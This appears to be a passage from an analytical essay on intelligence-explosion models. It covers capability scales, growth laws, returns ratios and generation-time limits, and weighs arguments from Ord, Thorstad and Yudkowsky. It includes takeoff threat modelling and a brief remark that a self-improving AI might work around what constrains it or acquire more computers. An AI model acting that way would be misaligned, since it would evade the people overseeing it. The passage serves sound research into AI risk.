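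At the rates Felten gives, a program that could take 64 per cent of the points from its predecessor had about 2.6 times the computing power, both early and late in the record. This holds whether we measure capability by Elo or by strength, and it is a reason to expect continued progress in chess to need ever more computing power. But people, not chess programs, designed and supplied the faster computers, so we can't get the slope of a design function from this record on any scale.

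Felten also pointed out that chess has a ceiling, because no player can do better than perfect play. Suppose a program errs on 1 per cent of its moves and plays 50 moves a game. It makes about one error every two games, so it should take at least a quarter of the points from a perfect opponent, which puts it within 200 Elo points of perfection. Felten cited an estimate of about 3600 for the perfect rating, when the best programs were rated about 3400 to 3500. The argument applies equally to Elo and strength, since the measures are similar in Ord's sense. But the ceiling comes from the rules of chess, and there is no reason to suppose that AI design has one at a comparable distance above human ability.

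### Percentages and infinite reliability

One reader objected that players can only be ranked. Felten replied that many other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in recognising images. But an error rate can mislead in the same way. Suppose each generation of a system makes half as many errors as the last on a fixed kind of task.

| Generation | Percentage correct | Tasks per failure | Doublings of tasks per failure |
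|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 75 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 93.75 | 16 | 4 |
| 5 | 96.9 | 32 | 5 |
| Slope | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

All three columns describe the same improvement. The percentage has to flatten because it can't exceed 100, so someone who plotted it might conclude that progress was running out, while someone who plotted tasks per failure might expect an explosion. The choice of column isn't evidence for either conclusion.

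Benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks for AI, usually report percentages. Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that we learn nothing real by extending trends in these scores unless the scores have natural units. Lizka notes that a designer can cluster the tasks around one level of difficulty, so a ten-point gain there may represent a different amount of progress from a ten-point gain elsewhere. The importance of a gain also depends on the job. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, where the last fraction of a per cent may be what counts, with a system that makes scientific breakthroughs, where even a low success rate could be transformative.

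The middle column is a simple version of the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. A system that never fails has an infinite mean time between failures, but its reliability is only 100 per cent. Ord compares this to a coordinate singularity in physics. An early mathematical description of a black hole had an infinite quantity at the edge, and physicists took decades to establish that this came from their choice of coordinates, unlike the infinity at the centre, which remained in any coordinates. Similarly, a measure of AI capability can become infinite on a particular date without anything about the AI itself becoming infinite.

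### Time horizons and IQ

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. The time horizon looks like a better scale than a percentage, because hours have a true zero and Lizka counts it among the more natural metrics. But equal numbers of hours may not represent equal amounts of capability.

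Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6, an increase of 426 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one new version would have added more capability than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the increase is about 1.3 doublings. Lewis also finds that each extra 6 percentage points on METR's tasks corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so steady growth in the percentage appears as exponential growth in the horizon.

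Lewis's explanation is that the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the outside testers on tasks taken from maintaining METR's software, but few people would call them ten times more capable. A "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular kind of worker. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* makes the related objection that time is generally a poor guide to a task's difficulty, and expresses doubt that a time horizon could describe what was unusual about Isaac Newton or James Watt. These objections don't change how the models rank, but they make a slope measured in hours hard to interpret.

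An infinite horizon would also mean less than it seems to. Ord points out that an AI could complete tasks of METR's kind with perfect reliability, at any length, and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. Another system might solve much harder computer problems with far less computing power. He concludes that time horizons are "probably not the right tool" for detecting an intelligence explosion, because they can go to infinity without other measures of intelligence doing so. (This doesn't prevent researchers from using them to estimate returns over a limited range.)

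IQ is an even worse scale for machines. A traditional IQ test ranks people and fits the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 145 is three standard deviations above average. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal increases in intelligence only by definition. On the same curve, about one person in 10⁷⁸⁴ would have an IQ of 1,000. The earlier example of designers with IQs of 1,000 and 1,001 illustrates the arithmetic of a slope, but no IQ test could measure such scores.

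The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many AI benchmarks. It treats each score as a point on an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. On Lewis's illustrative curve, a rise from 27 to 50 per cent counts as one unit of capability, and one from 50 to 88 per cent as two. These intervals come from the shape of the curve. If each benchmark may have a differently shaped curve, the scores establish only the order of the models. Lewis accepts that replacing the standard curve with another would hardly change the broad trend. But it could change the gaps between neighbouring models, and estimating a slope requires those gaps.

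### Measuring capability by research output

Another proposal is to measure an AI by the amount of AI research it can do. If a system contributes as much as 1,000 human researchers would under the same conditions, its capability is 1,000 human-researcher equivalents. This measure has a true zero and an understandable unit. It is also close to the quantity that matters for the explosion argument, because AI research produces the next system. If systems equivalent to 1,000 and 1,100 researchers build successors equivalent to 2,000 and 2,200, the slope is 2 and the log slope is 1, and both describe something researchers could in principle observe.

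We can measure a system's contribution to research by the labour it adds or by how much it speeds up progress. These differ because researchers duplicate one another's work, so ten times as many usually don't make progress ten times faster. Suppose the pace of research rises only with the square root of the number of researchers. A system that adds 99 researcher equivalents to a single person then multiplies labour by 100 but pace by only 10. If labour doubles each generation, the slope is 2 when we measure labour and about 1.4 when we measure pace. The log slope is 1 either way, because raising labour to a constant power multiplies every logarithmic gain by the same factor. This is a good reason to prefer the log slope for this kind of measure, although the conversion between labour and pace may not follow a constant power in practice.

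The number of equivalents also depends on which people and tasks we use for the comparison. A system might do routine programming as fast as 10,000 people but contribute little to choosing the next experiment. Some discoveries may also be beyond any number of ordinary researchers. An AI that made one might be only slightly better than the best person, but it would have no finite equivalent in ordinary researchers on that task, so the measure would have a coordinate singularity of its own.

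The amount of research labour is different from the intelligence of the researchers. Many recent models treat AI labour as computing power multiplied by how efficiently AI uses it. If efficiency doubles, twice as many copies can run on the same computers, but each copy may be no more intelligent than before. Ord calls this result a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. But current training methods rely on a clean way to grade an AI's answers, and he warns that even unlimited computing power might not bring success in areas without one. AI could therefore remain worse than people at some important tasks even after an enormous rise in researcher equivalents.

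Capability can also be measured in money, and Lewis considers economic indicators perhaps the least bad summary of AI progress because people already care about them. But they measure what capability is worth, and the same improvement can be worth very different amounts at different levels of capability. On the blog Freedom to Tinker (2018), Felten describes a simple model in which getting better at a task adds value mainly within one range of performance and adds little below or above it. He allows that getting better at one task may also improve performance on others. In an intelligence explosion, the task that matters most is designing AI, and an AI could get much better at that before its customers would pay any more for it.

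## Generation time and growth models of AI research

The slope determines how far a line of designers gets, but how soon it gets there also depends on the generation time, which is the time from one designer to a working successor. With a slope of 0.9, a line that begins with people at 100 and a system at 110 passes 190, which is 90 per cent of the way to its ceiling of 200, in 22 generations. That takes 11 years at six months per generation, or 22 weeks at one week per generation. From the same start, a line with a slope of 1.5 has no ceiling, but with ten-year generations it would take 50 years to pass 190.

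Yudkowsky has compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, much as Turing compared trains of thought to one. *Why AI may not foom*, an online essay that argues against a sudden takeoff, objects that the comparison offers little insight into the timescale. Neutron activity doubled every two minutes in Enrico Fermi's reactor experiment, but we can't infer how fast AI would improve from the behavior of neutrons.

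The same essay describes a scenario in which AI research begins in 2000 and leads in 2080 to an AI as good as all the world's AI researchers together. That AI adds one year's worth of research per year to a stock of 80 years' worth, so its software takes more than half a century to double in quality. But this calculation assumes that every year of research improves the software by the same amount. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, estimates with substantial uncertainty that the efficiency of AI software has been doubling about every six months. On that estimate, an AI that only matched the pace of the people it replaced would double its efficiency in about six months. Whether it would then speed up or slow down depends on how research turns into progress.

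### The growth law

Many recent models of AI research borrow a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. In models of AI research it is usually the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises.
- L is the amount of research labour.
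- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher, which sets the overall pace.
- λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast.
- β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort always produces the same percentage improvement. If β is 1, it produces the same absolute improvement, which is a smaller and smaller percentage of A.

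With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones attributed past exponential growth to population growth, which kept adding researchers. If L grows at a steady percentage rate, A eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. The ratio λ/β is the returns ratio r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. (When λ is 1, this holds even if the input doesn't grow steadily.) Researchers can therefore try to estimate r from records of human research, before AI does any research.

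Economists usually take λ to be at most 1, because people get in one another's way. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, points out that scientists have to put their ideas into words to share them, whereas the parts of one large machine could share everything in full detail. He expected a machine with n times the capacity to do much more than n times as much science, which would put λ above 1. This was a guess about machines nobody had built, but it is a reason not to assume that a λ measured on people will hold for AI.

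### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose AI does all the research. As in the labour explosion described earlier, the amount of labour is L = CA, where C is the computing power devoted to research. Putting this into the growth law gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ C^λ A^(λ−β). If C is constant, this rate rises with A when λ is greater than β, stays the same when they are equal, and falls when λ is smaller. Since r = λ/β, progress accelerates when r is above one.

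Each time A doubles, its growth rate is multiplied by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With λ = 1, the second factor is 2^(1/r − 1). The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | If the trend continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 85 years | linear growth |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 4.5 years | growth as time to the power 2.3 |
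| 0.9 | 1.08 | 14 months | growth as time to the power 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 months | exponential growth |
| 1.1 | 0.94 | 8 months | infinite after 16 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months | infinite after 3.4 months |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand. They take only 14 months when r is 0.9, even though each doubling takes longer than the last, compared with 8 months when r is 1.1. As with slopes close to one, someone living through the first year might hardly notice whether r was above or below one. Forethought makes a similar point about an r of 0.7, where the first five doublings would take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency would rise about thirtyfold in less than a year, even as progress slowed.

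Forethought illustrates the boundary with an AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, after which the same computers can run two copies. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress "fizzles". If the next doubling takes 3 papers and the one after that 4.5, they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and any number of doublings fits within eight months if the pattern continues. Each efficiency doubling doubles the number of AIs, so progress accelerates if the next doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last. *Why AI may not foom* draws the same boundary by sorting improvements into tiers that each double software quality and asking whether each tier is twice as hard as the one before.

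Research gets harder in both of Forethought's examples. Diminishing returns in this sense (β above zero) are therefore compatible with accelerating progress. An opponent of the explosion argument has to show that the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI labour.

The starting speed is a separate question from r. Forethought expects that a company with enough computers to train a leading AI could then use them to run copies of it, probably hundreds of thousands based on 2025 figures. It guesses that the doubling time might fall from six months to one or two months when AI takes over the research. But the first AIs able to do the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, even ten million of them would do no more work than a few thousand people, and the first doubling would take longer.

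The derivation also assumes that AI does all of the work. If people still had to do a tenth of it at their old speed, unlimited AI labour could make research at most ten times faster. L counts only labour, but AI research also needs computers for experiments. With a fixed stock of computers, extra AI researchers might have to wait to run their experiments, so a value of r measured while computing power was growing could be too high when it is fixed.

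### Two meanings of "below one"

People say there will be no explosion if the slope is below one, or if r is below one, but these conditions lead to different outcomes. Capability has a ceiling if the slope stays at or below some fixed number less than one, whereas an r below one makes growth slower than exponential without imposing a ceiling. For example, if r is one half, capability grows linearly forever.

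We can compare them by turning the growth law into a design function. Let a designer at x work for a fixed length of time, keep everything that earlier designers achieved and add improvements at the rate it starts with. It then builds a system at

f(x) = x + c x^(1+λ−β),

where c combines the constants and the length of the step. The log slope of this function is

[x + (1+λ−β) c x^(1+λ−β)] / [x + c x^(1+λ−β)].

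The numerator and denominator of the log slope differ only by the factor 1+λ−β, so the log slope is below one exactly when λ is less than β, which is when r is below one. The two claims agree up to this point. But when r is below one, the gain shrinks relative to x as capability grows, until the numerator and denominator are both almost equal to x. The log slope therefore climbs towards one and is not bounded away from it, so the line need not level off.

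For example, if λ is 1 and r is 0.5, then β is 2, the exponent 1+λ−β is zero, and f(x) = x + c. If c is 10, every designer adds ten points. The slope is then exactly 1, while the log slope is 0.91 at x = 100 and 0.99 at x = 1,000. Someone who says that "returns are below one" for this process could mean r or the log slope, but not the slope.

Naam's model, with its constant log slope of one half, has a ceiling because each designer starts from scratch. The ceiling disappears if each designer inherits the work of its predecessors. As before, a designer at x does 4x units of work per generation, and a mind at y takes y² units to build. The team does 4 units of work and builds a mind at 2. That mind does another 8 units, bringing the total to 12, and builds one at 3.5. The next two minds are at 5.1 and 6.8, and the gains approach two points per generation. r is still 0.5, because doubling the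 total work gives only half a doubling of intelligence. AI research seems closer to this second version, since developers who build a new model keep the ideas and code behind the old one.

A writer in an online discussion of takeoff proposed a toy model with the same structure. An AI does research at a rate equal to its intelligence, and its intelligence is the total research done so far, raised to a power α. (With λ = 1, this α is r.) Intelligence grows as the square root of time if α is one third, linearly if α is one half, and as the square of time if α is two thirds. If α is one, it grows exponentially, and after 1,000 steps it is a number with more than 300 digits. The writer also tried a much harsher assumption, that intelligence is the logarithm of total research, and found that it was still below 17 after a million steps.

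The writer concluded that an explosion requires a task with no diminishing returns, which seemed unlikely. A reply pointed out that α = 1, where twice the research gives twice the intelligence, is not a natural upper limit, because researchers' tricks often add a percentage rather than a fixed amount. If every trick made the AI 10 per cent better and tricks got no harder to find, intelligence would grow faster than any power of total research. The reply also cited computer chips. Their performance and the research spending on them both grew exponentially, but performance grew faster, which implies an α above one. The toy model correctly locates the boundary, but it takes α as an input, so we can't use it to determine whether AI research lies above or below that boundary.

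Another participant plotted total research instead of intelligence. Total research grows faster than linearly for every α above zero, even when intelligence seems to be slowing down. On both graphs, the boundary between slower and faster than exponential growth is α = 1.

### Why a fixed generation time rules out an asymptote

When r is above one, the growth law leads to infinite efficiency at a finite date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the waiting time until that date as 1 / ((λ−β)g), where g is the initial growth rate. The paper's example, meant only as an illustration, uses an estimate of 0.39 for λ−β, which makes r 1.39, and an efficiency that initially doubles about every four and a half months. The waiting time is then about 17 months.

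On a graph, capability climbs towards a vertical asymptote at that date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord's August 2026 paper, uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β rather than for λ/β. With λ = 1, Ord's exponent is 2 − 1/r in our notation, so the two quantities pass one at the same point but differ everywhere else. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. People who use these models typically expect something the model omits to take over before that date.

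The growth law omits generation time. In the law, each improvement speeds up research as soon as it appears, but in practice someone has to turn it into a working system first. If that always takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date, and finitely many generations can produce only finite capability.

Li and colleagues reach the same result by adding a fixed delay to the growth law. With r above one, efficiency no longer becomes infinite in finite time, but the total number of doublings is eventually multiplied by r during each delay. If r is 1.39 and the delay is six months, ten doublings become about 14, then 19, then 27 within 18 months. Twenty-seven doublings multiply efficiency by more than 100 million, so growth may still be too fast for anyone to manage even with a fixed generation time.

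Generation times could also shrink. Ord proves that capability then heads for infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, because infinitely many steps then fit into a finite time.
2. The gains add up to infinity. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

Capability passes every finite level within a finite time if the generation times have a finite sum and the capability gains do not. If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many generations happen by any date. If the gains have a finite sum, capability stays below some bound even after infinitely many generations.

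Suppose the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so all the generations fit within two years. The line that stalls below 120 still stalls there, because it fails the second condition. A line that adds ten points per generation becomes infinite after two years. So does a line whose gains shrink as 10, 10/2, 10/3 and so on, which grew extremely slowly when generations had a fixed length. The runaway growth here comes almost entirely from the shrinking generation times, and the gains only have to avoid shrinking too quickly.

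An asymptote is a poor test for a fast takeoff, though, as two of Ord's own examples show when we put dates on them. In one, the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each generation multiplies capability A by 2^A. These times add up to infinity, so there is no asymptote. But if the first generation takes a year and A starts at 1, capability reaches 2,048 in less than two years, and the next generation, three months later, raises it to a number with 620 digits. In the other example, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to capability. This process meets both conditions for an asymptote, but the asymptote is about 101 years away. Ord's theorem classifies both processes correctly, but the one without an asymptote grows far faster for the first century.

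Doubling times can mislead for a related reason. Suppose each generation takes six months, and successive generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The doubling time falls from six months to three months, then to six weeks and then to three weeks. There can't be an asymptote, because the generations never get shorter, but someone who tracked only doubling times would see them heading for zero and might predict one.

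### Solomonoff's model

The clearest example of shrinking generation times dates from 1985. Solomonoff observed that the computing power a dollar could buy was doubling about every four years, thanks to a few thousand creative scientists and engineers. He reasoned that buying enough AI to match the whole community of computer scientists would give the field twice as many researchers, so computing power per dollar would next double in two years instead of four.

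He described this with two equations. Let c be the size of the research community, including AI, with c = 1 for the human community alone. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the annual spending on AI researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = ac.

In the first equation, the community grows as fast as spending can buy new machines. In the second, computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. The constant a is set so that people alone would double computing power per dollar every four years. For any positive spending, c becomes infinite at a finite date. If annual spending could buy a second research community at the initial price, this takes less than five years. It takes about 11 years with a tenth of that spending and a little over 21 with a hundredth.

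Solomonoff also included the cost of hardware in the model. He guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring this down to $100 million, and spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" in about 11 years. He didn't take the infinity literally, since infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. But he thought growth by a factor of at least 100 in those 11 years was very likely.

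The second equation makes an explosion far too easy. It contains nothing like β, so the same researchers produce the same percentage improvement forever, and r is in effect infinite. Ord objects that sustaining the real trend in chips has taken more and more labour and capital. He adds that there are practical limits to how quickly people can produce a new generation of faster chips, especially one that needs a new manufacturing method.

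According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the speed-up need not be exponential. The model still has an asymptote if the speed of the nth generation of machines grows as n², but not if it grows only as n. The model therefore allows some diminishing returns. But if manufacture takes some minimum time, generation times cannot approach zero and there is no asymptote.

### The likely floor on generation time

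The *Superintelligence FAQ* gives a popular version of Solomonoff's argument, in which an AI begins by making forty breakthroughs a year and each one speeds it up by 10 per cent. The times between breakthroughs add up to about 100 days, so infinitely many would happen by mid-April of the first year. But the two-hundredth would have to take less than five milliseconds, including any time needed to test and apply it.

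Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some feedback loops in AI development take decades, such as designing a successor to the lithography that prints the finest features on chips. Improving pretraining, the long first phase of training a model, takes months. An AI can take just seconds to redesign its scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in stages. But a scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects improvements from the fast loops to run out quickly if nothing else changes.

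Training is the most obvious slow step for software. Forethought argues that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten it. If training takes two months and algorithms become 30 times more efficient, developers could cut the training time to a third and still have a factor of ten left for a more capable model. Forethought concludes that training would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent one. Ord expects training times to reach a minimum eventually, which seems to rule out a true asymptote. Takeoff could still be fast if that minimum is low enough. If each generation took a month and multiplied efficiency by ten, efficiency would rise a trillionfold in a year.

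Ord sketches what might happen if generation times fall to a minimum and each generation improves capability by a constant factor. Growth is exponential at first, at a rate set by the speed of human researchers. It then becomes faster than exponential, because generation times fall as AI takes over the work and does it at machine speed. Once generation times reach the minimum, growth is exponential again but at a much higher rate, and it eventually slows as capability approaches a ceiling.

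He stresses that growth without an asymptote isn't necessarily safe. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress, which could cause many of the same dangers.

### Why measurements cannot settle the question

Ord's warning about measurements over a limited range also applies to the asymptote. In the continuous version, where dA/dt is a function of A, the time to reach infinity is the sum of the times needed for each small gain in A, and measurements over a finite range determine only part of that sum. The same is true of discrete generations, because both of Ord's conditions concern infinitely many of them.

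A rising growth rate doesn't establish that AI capability is heading for a vertical asymptote. If capability grew at a rate of 10 per cent a month, then 20, then 30, and the rate kept rising by ten points a month, capability would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and stay finite at every date. Many people would infer an asymptote from the first three rates because, in the standard growth law, all growth that is faster than exponential has one. The prediction therefore depends on the assumed form of the growth law as well as the measurements. Small errors in r also matter, because values of 0.95 and 1.05 have opposite long-run outcomes and no current measure of capability is precise enough to separate them reliably.

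Detecting acceleration takes time even when the form of the law is known. Li and colleagues derive a formula for how many improvements an ideal observer must see to tell whether they are arriving at a constant rate or at a rate that rises by a known percentage with each one. The observer knows the initial rate and sees every improvement as it arrives. If each improvement raises efficiency by 10 per cent and λ−β is 0.39, the observer needs about 29 improvements for an error rate of 5 per cent. By then efficiency has risen about sixteenfold, and roughly two thirds of the time to the asymptote has passed. With improvements of 1 per cent, the observer needs about 130, but they arrive faster, and only about two fifths of the time has passed. Real observers would do worse, since they see papers and model releases rather than every effective idea.

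If λ−β might be very close to zero, the date becomes almost impossible to predict. The waiting time in the simple formula grows without limit as λ−β falls towards zero, and Li and colleagues show that its average can be infinite even if an explosion is certain to happen eventually.

Generation times are easier to observe than r, because a company knows when it began work on a model and when that model was ready to help with the next one. Ord suggests it may be good policy to require leading AI companies to report these times, especially for pretraining and the later stage in which a model practises on tasks with checkable answers.

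## Arguments from evolution, human inventors and computer chips

For decades no AI could do AI research, so people had to infer the slope from other things that improve, such as brains, tools and computer chips. In none of these cases does each designer build a better designer, so they are only indirect evidence about the design function.

### Turing and the average person

Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis by remarking that relatively small differences in people's design capacities seem to lead to large differences in what they design. His example is the difference between Alan Turing and an average person, which led to the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". He therefore thinks a 10 per cent increase in ability would probably produce a gain of well over 10 per cent in the next generation.

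Chalmers is in effect claiming that the design function f is steep around human ability. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that we can't infer from f being steep at one point that it stays steep. He adds that Chalmers chose a point very early in the history of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Thorstad accepts that early research often has constant or increasing returns, and doubts only that they last through many rounds of self-improvement.

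He also accuses Chalmers of conflating intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Even if we consider only design ability, it isn't obvious that Turing's machines had any, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small. One could take the computer itself as evidence that the gap was enormous.

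This last objection seems the most damaging. Chalmers has no measurement of the gap between the designers that is separate from the gap between their designs, so we can't get a slope from his example. Turing's machines were also far worse designers than Turing, so the level condition failed. As we saw with f(x) = x²/100, a steep slope below the fixed point makes each generation worse than the last.

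In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) infers from the example of John von Neumann that large gains in scientific productivity don't require large increases in brain size. Von Neumann's brain was less than twice the average size, but his scientific output was far more than twice the average. This is evidence against one kind of obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't give a figure for the slope.

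### Thorstad's case for diminishing growth

Thorstad argues against the prediction that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He thinks this claim needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often stops. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

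This is a fair demand of anyone who predicts an asymptote, but a fast takeoff requires less. Even the line with a log slope of 0.9, described earlier, rises about a thousandfold before it levels off.

Thorstad's best evidence is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easiest fish first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, took 18 times as much research effort to sustain in 2014 as in 1971.

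Thorstad thinks AI researchers would cope better than humans with one cause of the decline, the growing stock of knowledge that researchers have to master. But they too would run out of easy discoveries.

These records are good evidence that β is above zero in the growth law, but a positive β is compatible with accelerating progress. For chips, research effort doubled about four times between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times. Ideas got much harder to find, but each doubling of effort still went with several doublings of the transistor count. Thorstad is right that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many cycles of self-improvement, but the growth in AI labour would compound over the same cycles.

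He also expects bottlenecks, where the parts of a process that engineers can't speed up hold back the rest. Some algorithms may already be close to the best possible, and better hardware requires mines, factories and a lot of energy. Chips face similar limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, circuits overheat if they use too much power, and new plants cost billions of dollars. These limits make it unlikely that hardware will improve thousands of times faster overnight. It is less clear how much they would slow an AI that improved its software on existing computers.

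Thorstad's remaining argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers in 2022 would have been 33 million times more intelligent than those in 1972, which few people would accept.

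The dispute over Elo ratings is a reason for caution, since growth that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizons are now an obvious candidate, despite the problems with that scale. Whatever the scale, the survey compares computing power with performance, while the slope compares designers with the systems they design.

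### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky calls the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it think more or better.

He introduces the idea with Fermi's reactor experiment, which produced the first artificial nuclear chain reaction in Chicago in 1942. The important number is k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces through fission. Fermi's team raised k by slowly withdrawing a rod that absorbed neutrons. At first, the neutron level rose after each step and then levelled off. When the team pulled the rod out another twelve inches, k reached 1.0006 and the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until they shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

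Here k plays the same role as a constant slope. When k is below one, a steady supply of neutrons produces a total proportional to 1 / (1 − k), just as a line of designers with slope s gains a total of g / (1 − s).

The reactor also shows why generation time matters. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, when fission products decayed. Without these delayed neutrons, k was only 0.9946, so the chain reaction needed them to keep going. If k had been 1.0006 without them, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast as it did.

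Yudkowsky distinguishes three possible outcomes for AI:

- **k below one.** An AI needs exponentially more work for each linear gain, so the process fizzles. For example, suppose its gain is the natural logarithm of the work it does. With 1,000 units of work it gains 6.91. If it reinvests that gain as extra work, the total rises by less than 0.01.
- **k slightly above one.** AI speeds up the world economy gradually, and growth stays roughly exponential. Yudkowsky attributes approximately this view to the economist Robin Hanson.
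- **k well above one, with fast reinvestment.** An AI rewrites its software or obtains more of the computers that already exist, without waiting for new chip factories. This is the outcome Yudkowsky expects, although he is unsure whether the main rise would take seconds or years.

Yudkowsky says he doesn't mean the reactor as an argument by analogy, and he points out that an AI might look for a way around whatever was holding it back, while uranium doesn't try to push an absorbing rod back out. This partly answers Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, because an AI that couldn't get better chips could work on algorithms instead, for as long as there were good improvements left to find.

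### What the growth of human brains can show

Yudkowsky's main evidence that k is well above one comes from the evolution of human ancestors. The step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took roughly 3.2 million years, and the step from there to *Homo sapiens* took another 1.8 million. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, the second interval should have been far longer than the first. He also thinks brain size grew at a steady or moderately increasing rate.

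Evolution improved these brains at a pace that didn't depend on how intelligent they were. Yudkowsky then asks what would happen if a mind did the work of improving itself. The toy model described earlier has the same feedback, because its AI does research at a rate equal to its intelligence.

If intelligence is proportional to the total effort spent on it, a self-improving AI is exactly on the boundary, with an r of one. Slightly lower returns would make its growth slower than exponential. Yudkowsky describes evolution's returns as "linear or moderately superlinear", so a small error in reading the fossil record could change his conclusion.

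A more direct problem, which Yudkowsky discusses at length, is that natural selection may have acted more strongly on brains as our ancestors came to rely on them. If so, brain size could have risen steadily even though each unit of selection achieved less.

He answers with a standard result in population genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the population, and takes about 2 ln(N) / s generations to do so, where N is the population size. A mutation with a 3 per cent advantage therefore has a 6 per cent chance, and takes 875 generations in a population of 500,000. With a 0.1 per cent advantage, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent and the time rises to about 26,000 generations. If the benefits of further mutations had become tiny, evolution would have almost stopped.

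This puts a lower limit on how much the mutations helped their carriers reproduce, but it doesn't put the same limit on how much they added to intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that a small mental advantage might have brought a large reproductive one, for example if everyone wanted to mate with whoever seemed slightly cleverer.

Yudkowsky also argues from the energy that brains use. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 per cent. If extra thinking had little value, evolution should have favoured keeping the saving and shrinking the brain. Instead, brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so better algorithms must have made larger brains more worthwhile. Yudkowsky admits that this is very weak evidence of how large the returns were, but it counts against the view that every gain in intelligence requires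 an exponential increase in hardware.

Even if evolution had good returns, AI developers might not. Yudkowsky expects engineers to find most things easier than evolution did, because they can plan ahead. Evolution, for example, has produced a freely rotating wheel only a handful of times, since half a wheel is rarely useful. But the slope depends on how quickly the difficulty rises, not just on how high it is. He grants that engineers might find the early stages far easier than evolution did and the last stage only slightly easier, although this would astonish him.

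Part of the human advantage may also have been a one-time gain. Chimpanzees already had excellent vision, movement and social skills, and our ancestors may have added the one major ability that was missing, such as using symbols or passing on accumulated knowledge. Such a gain wouldn't imply that AI could make another.

### Hanson's case from economic history

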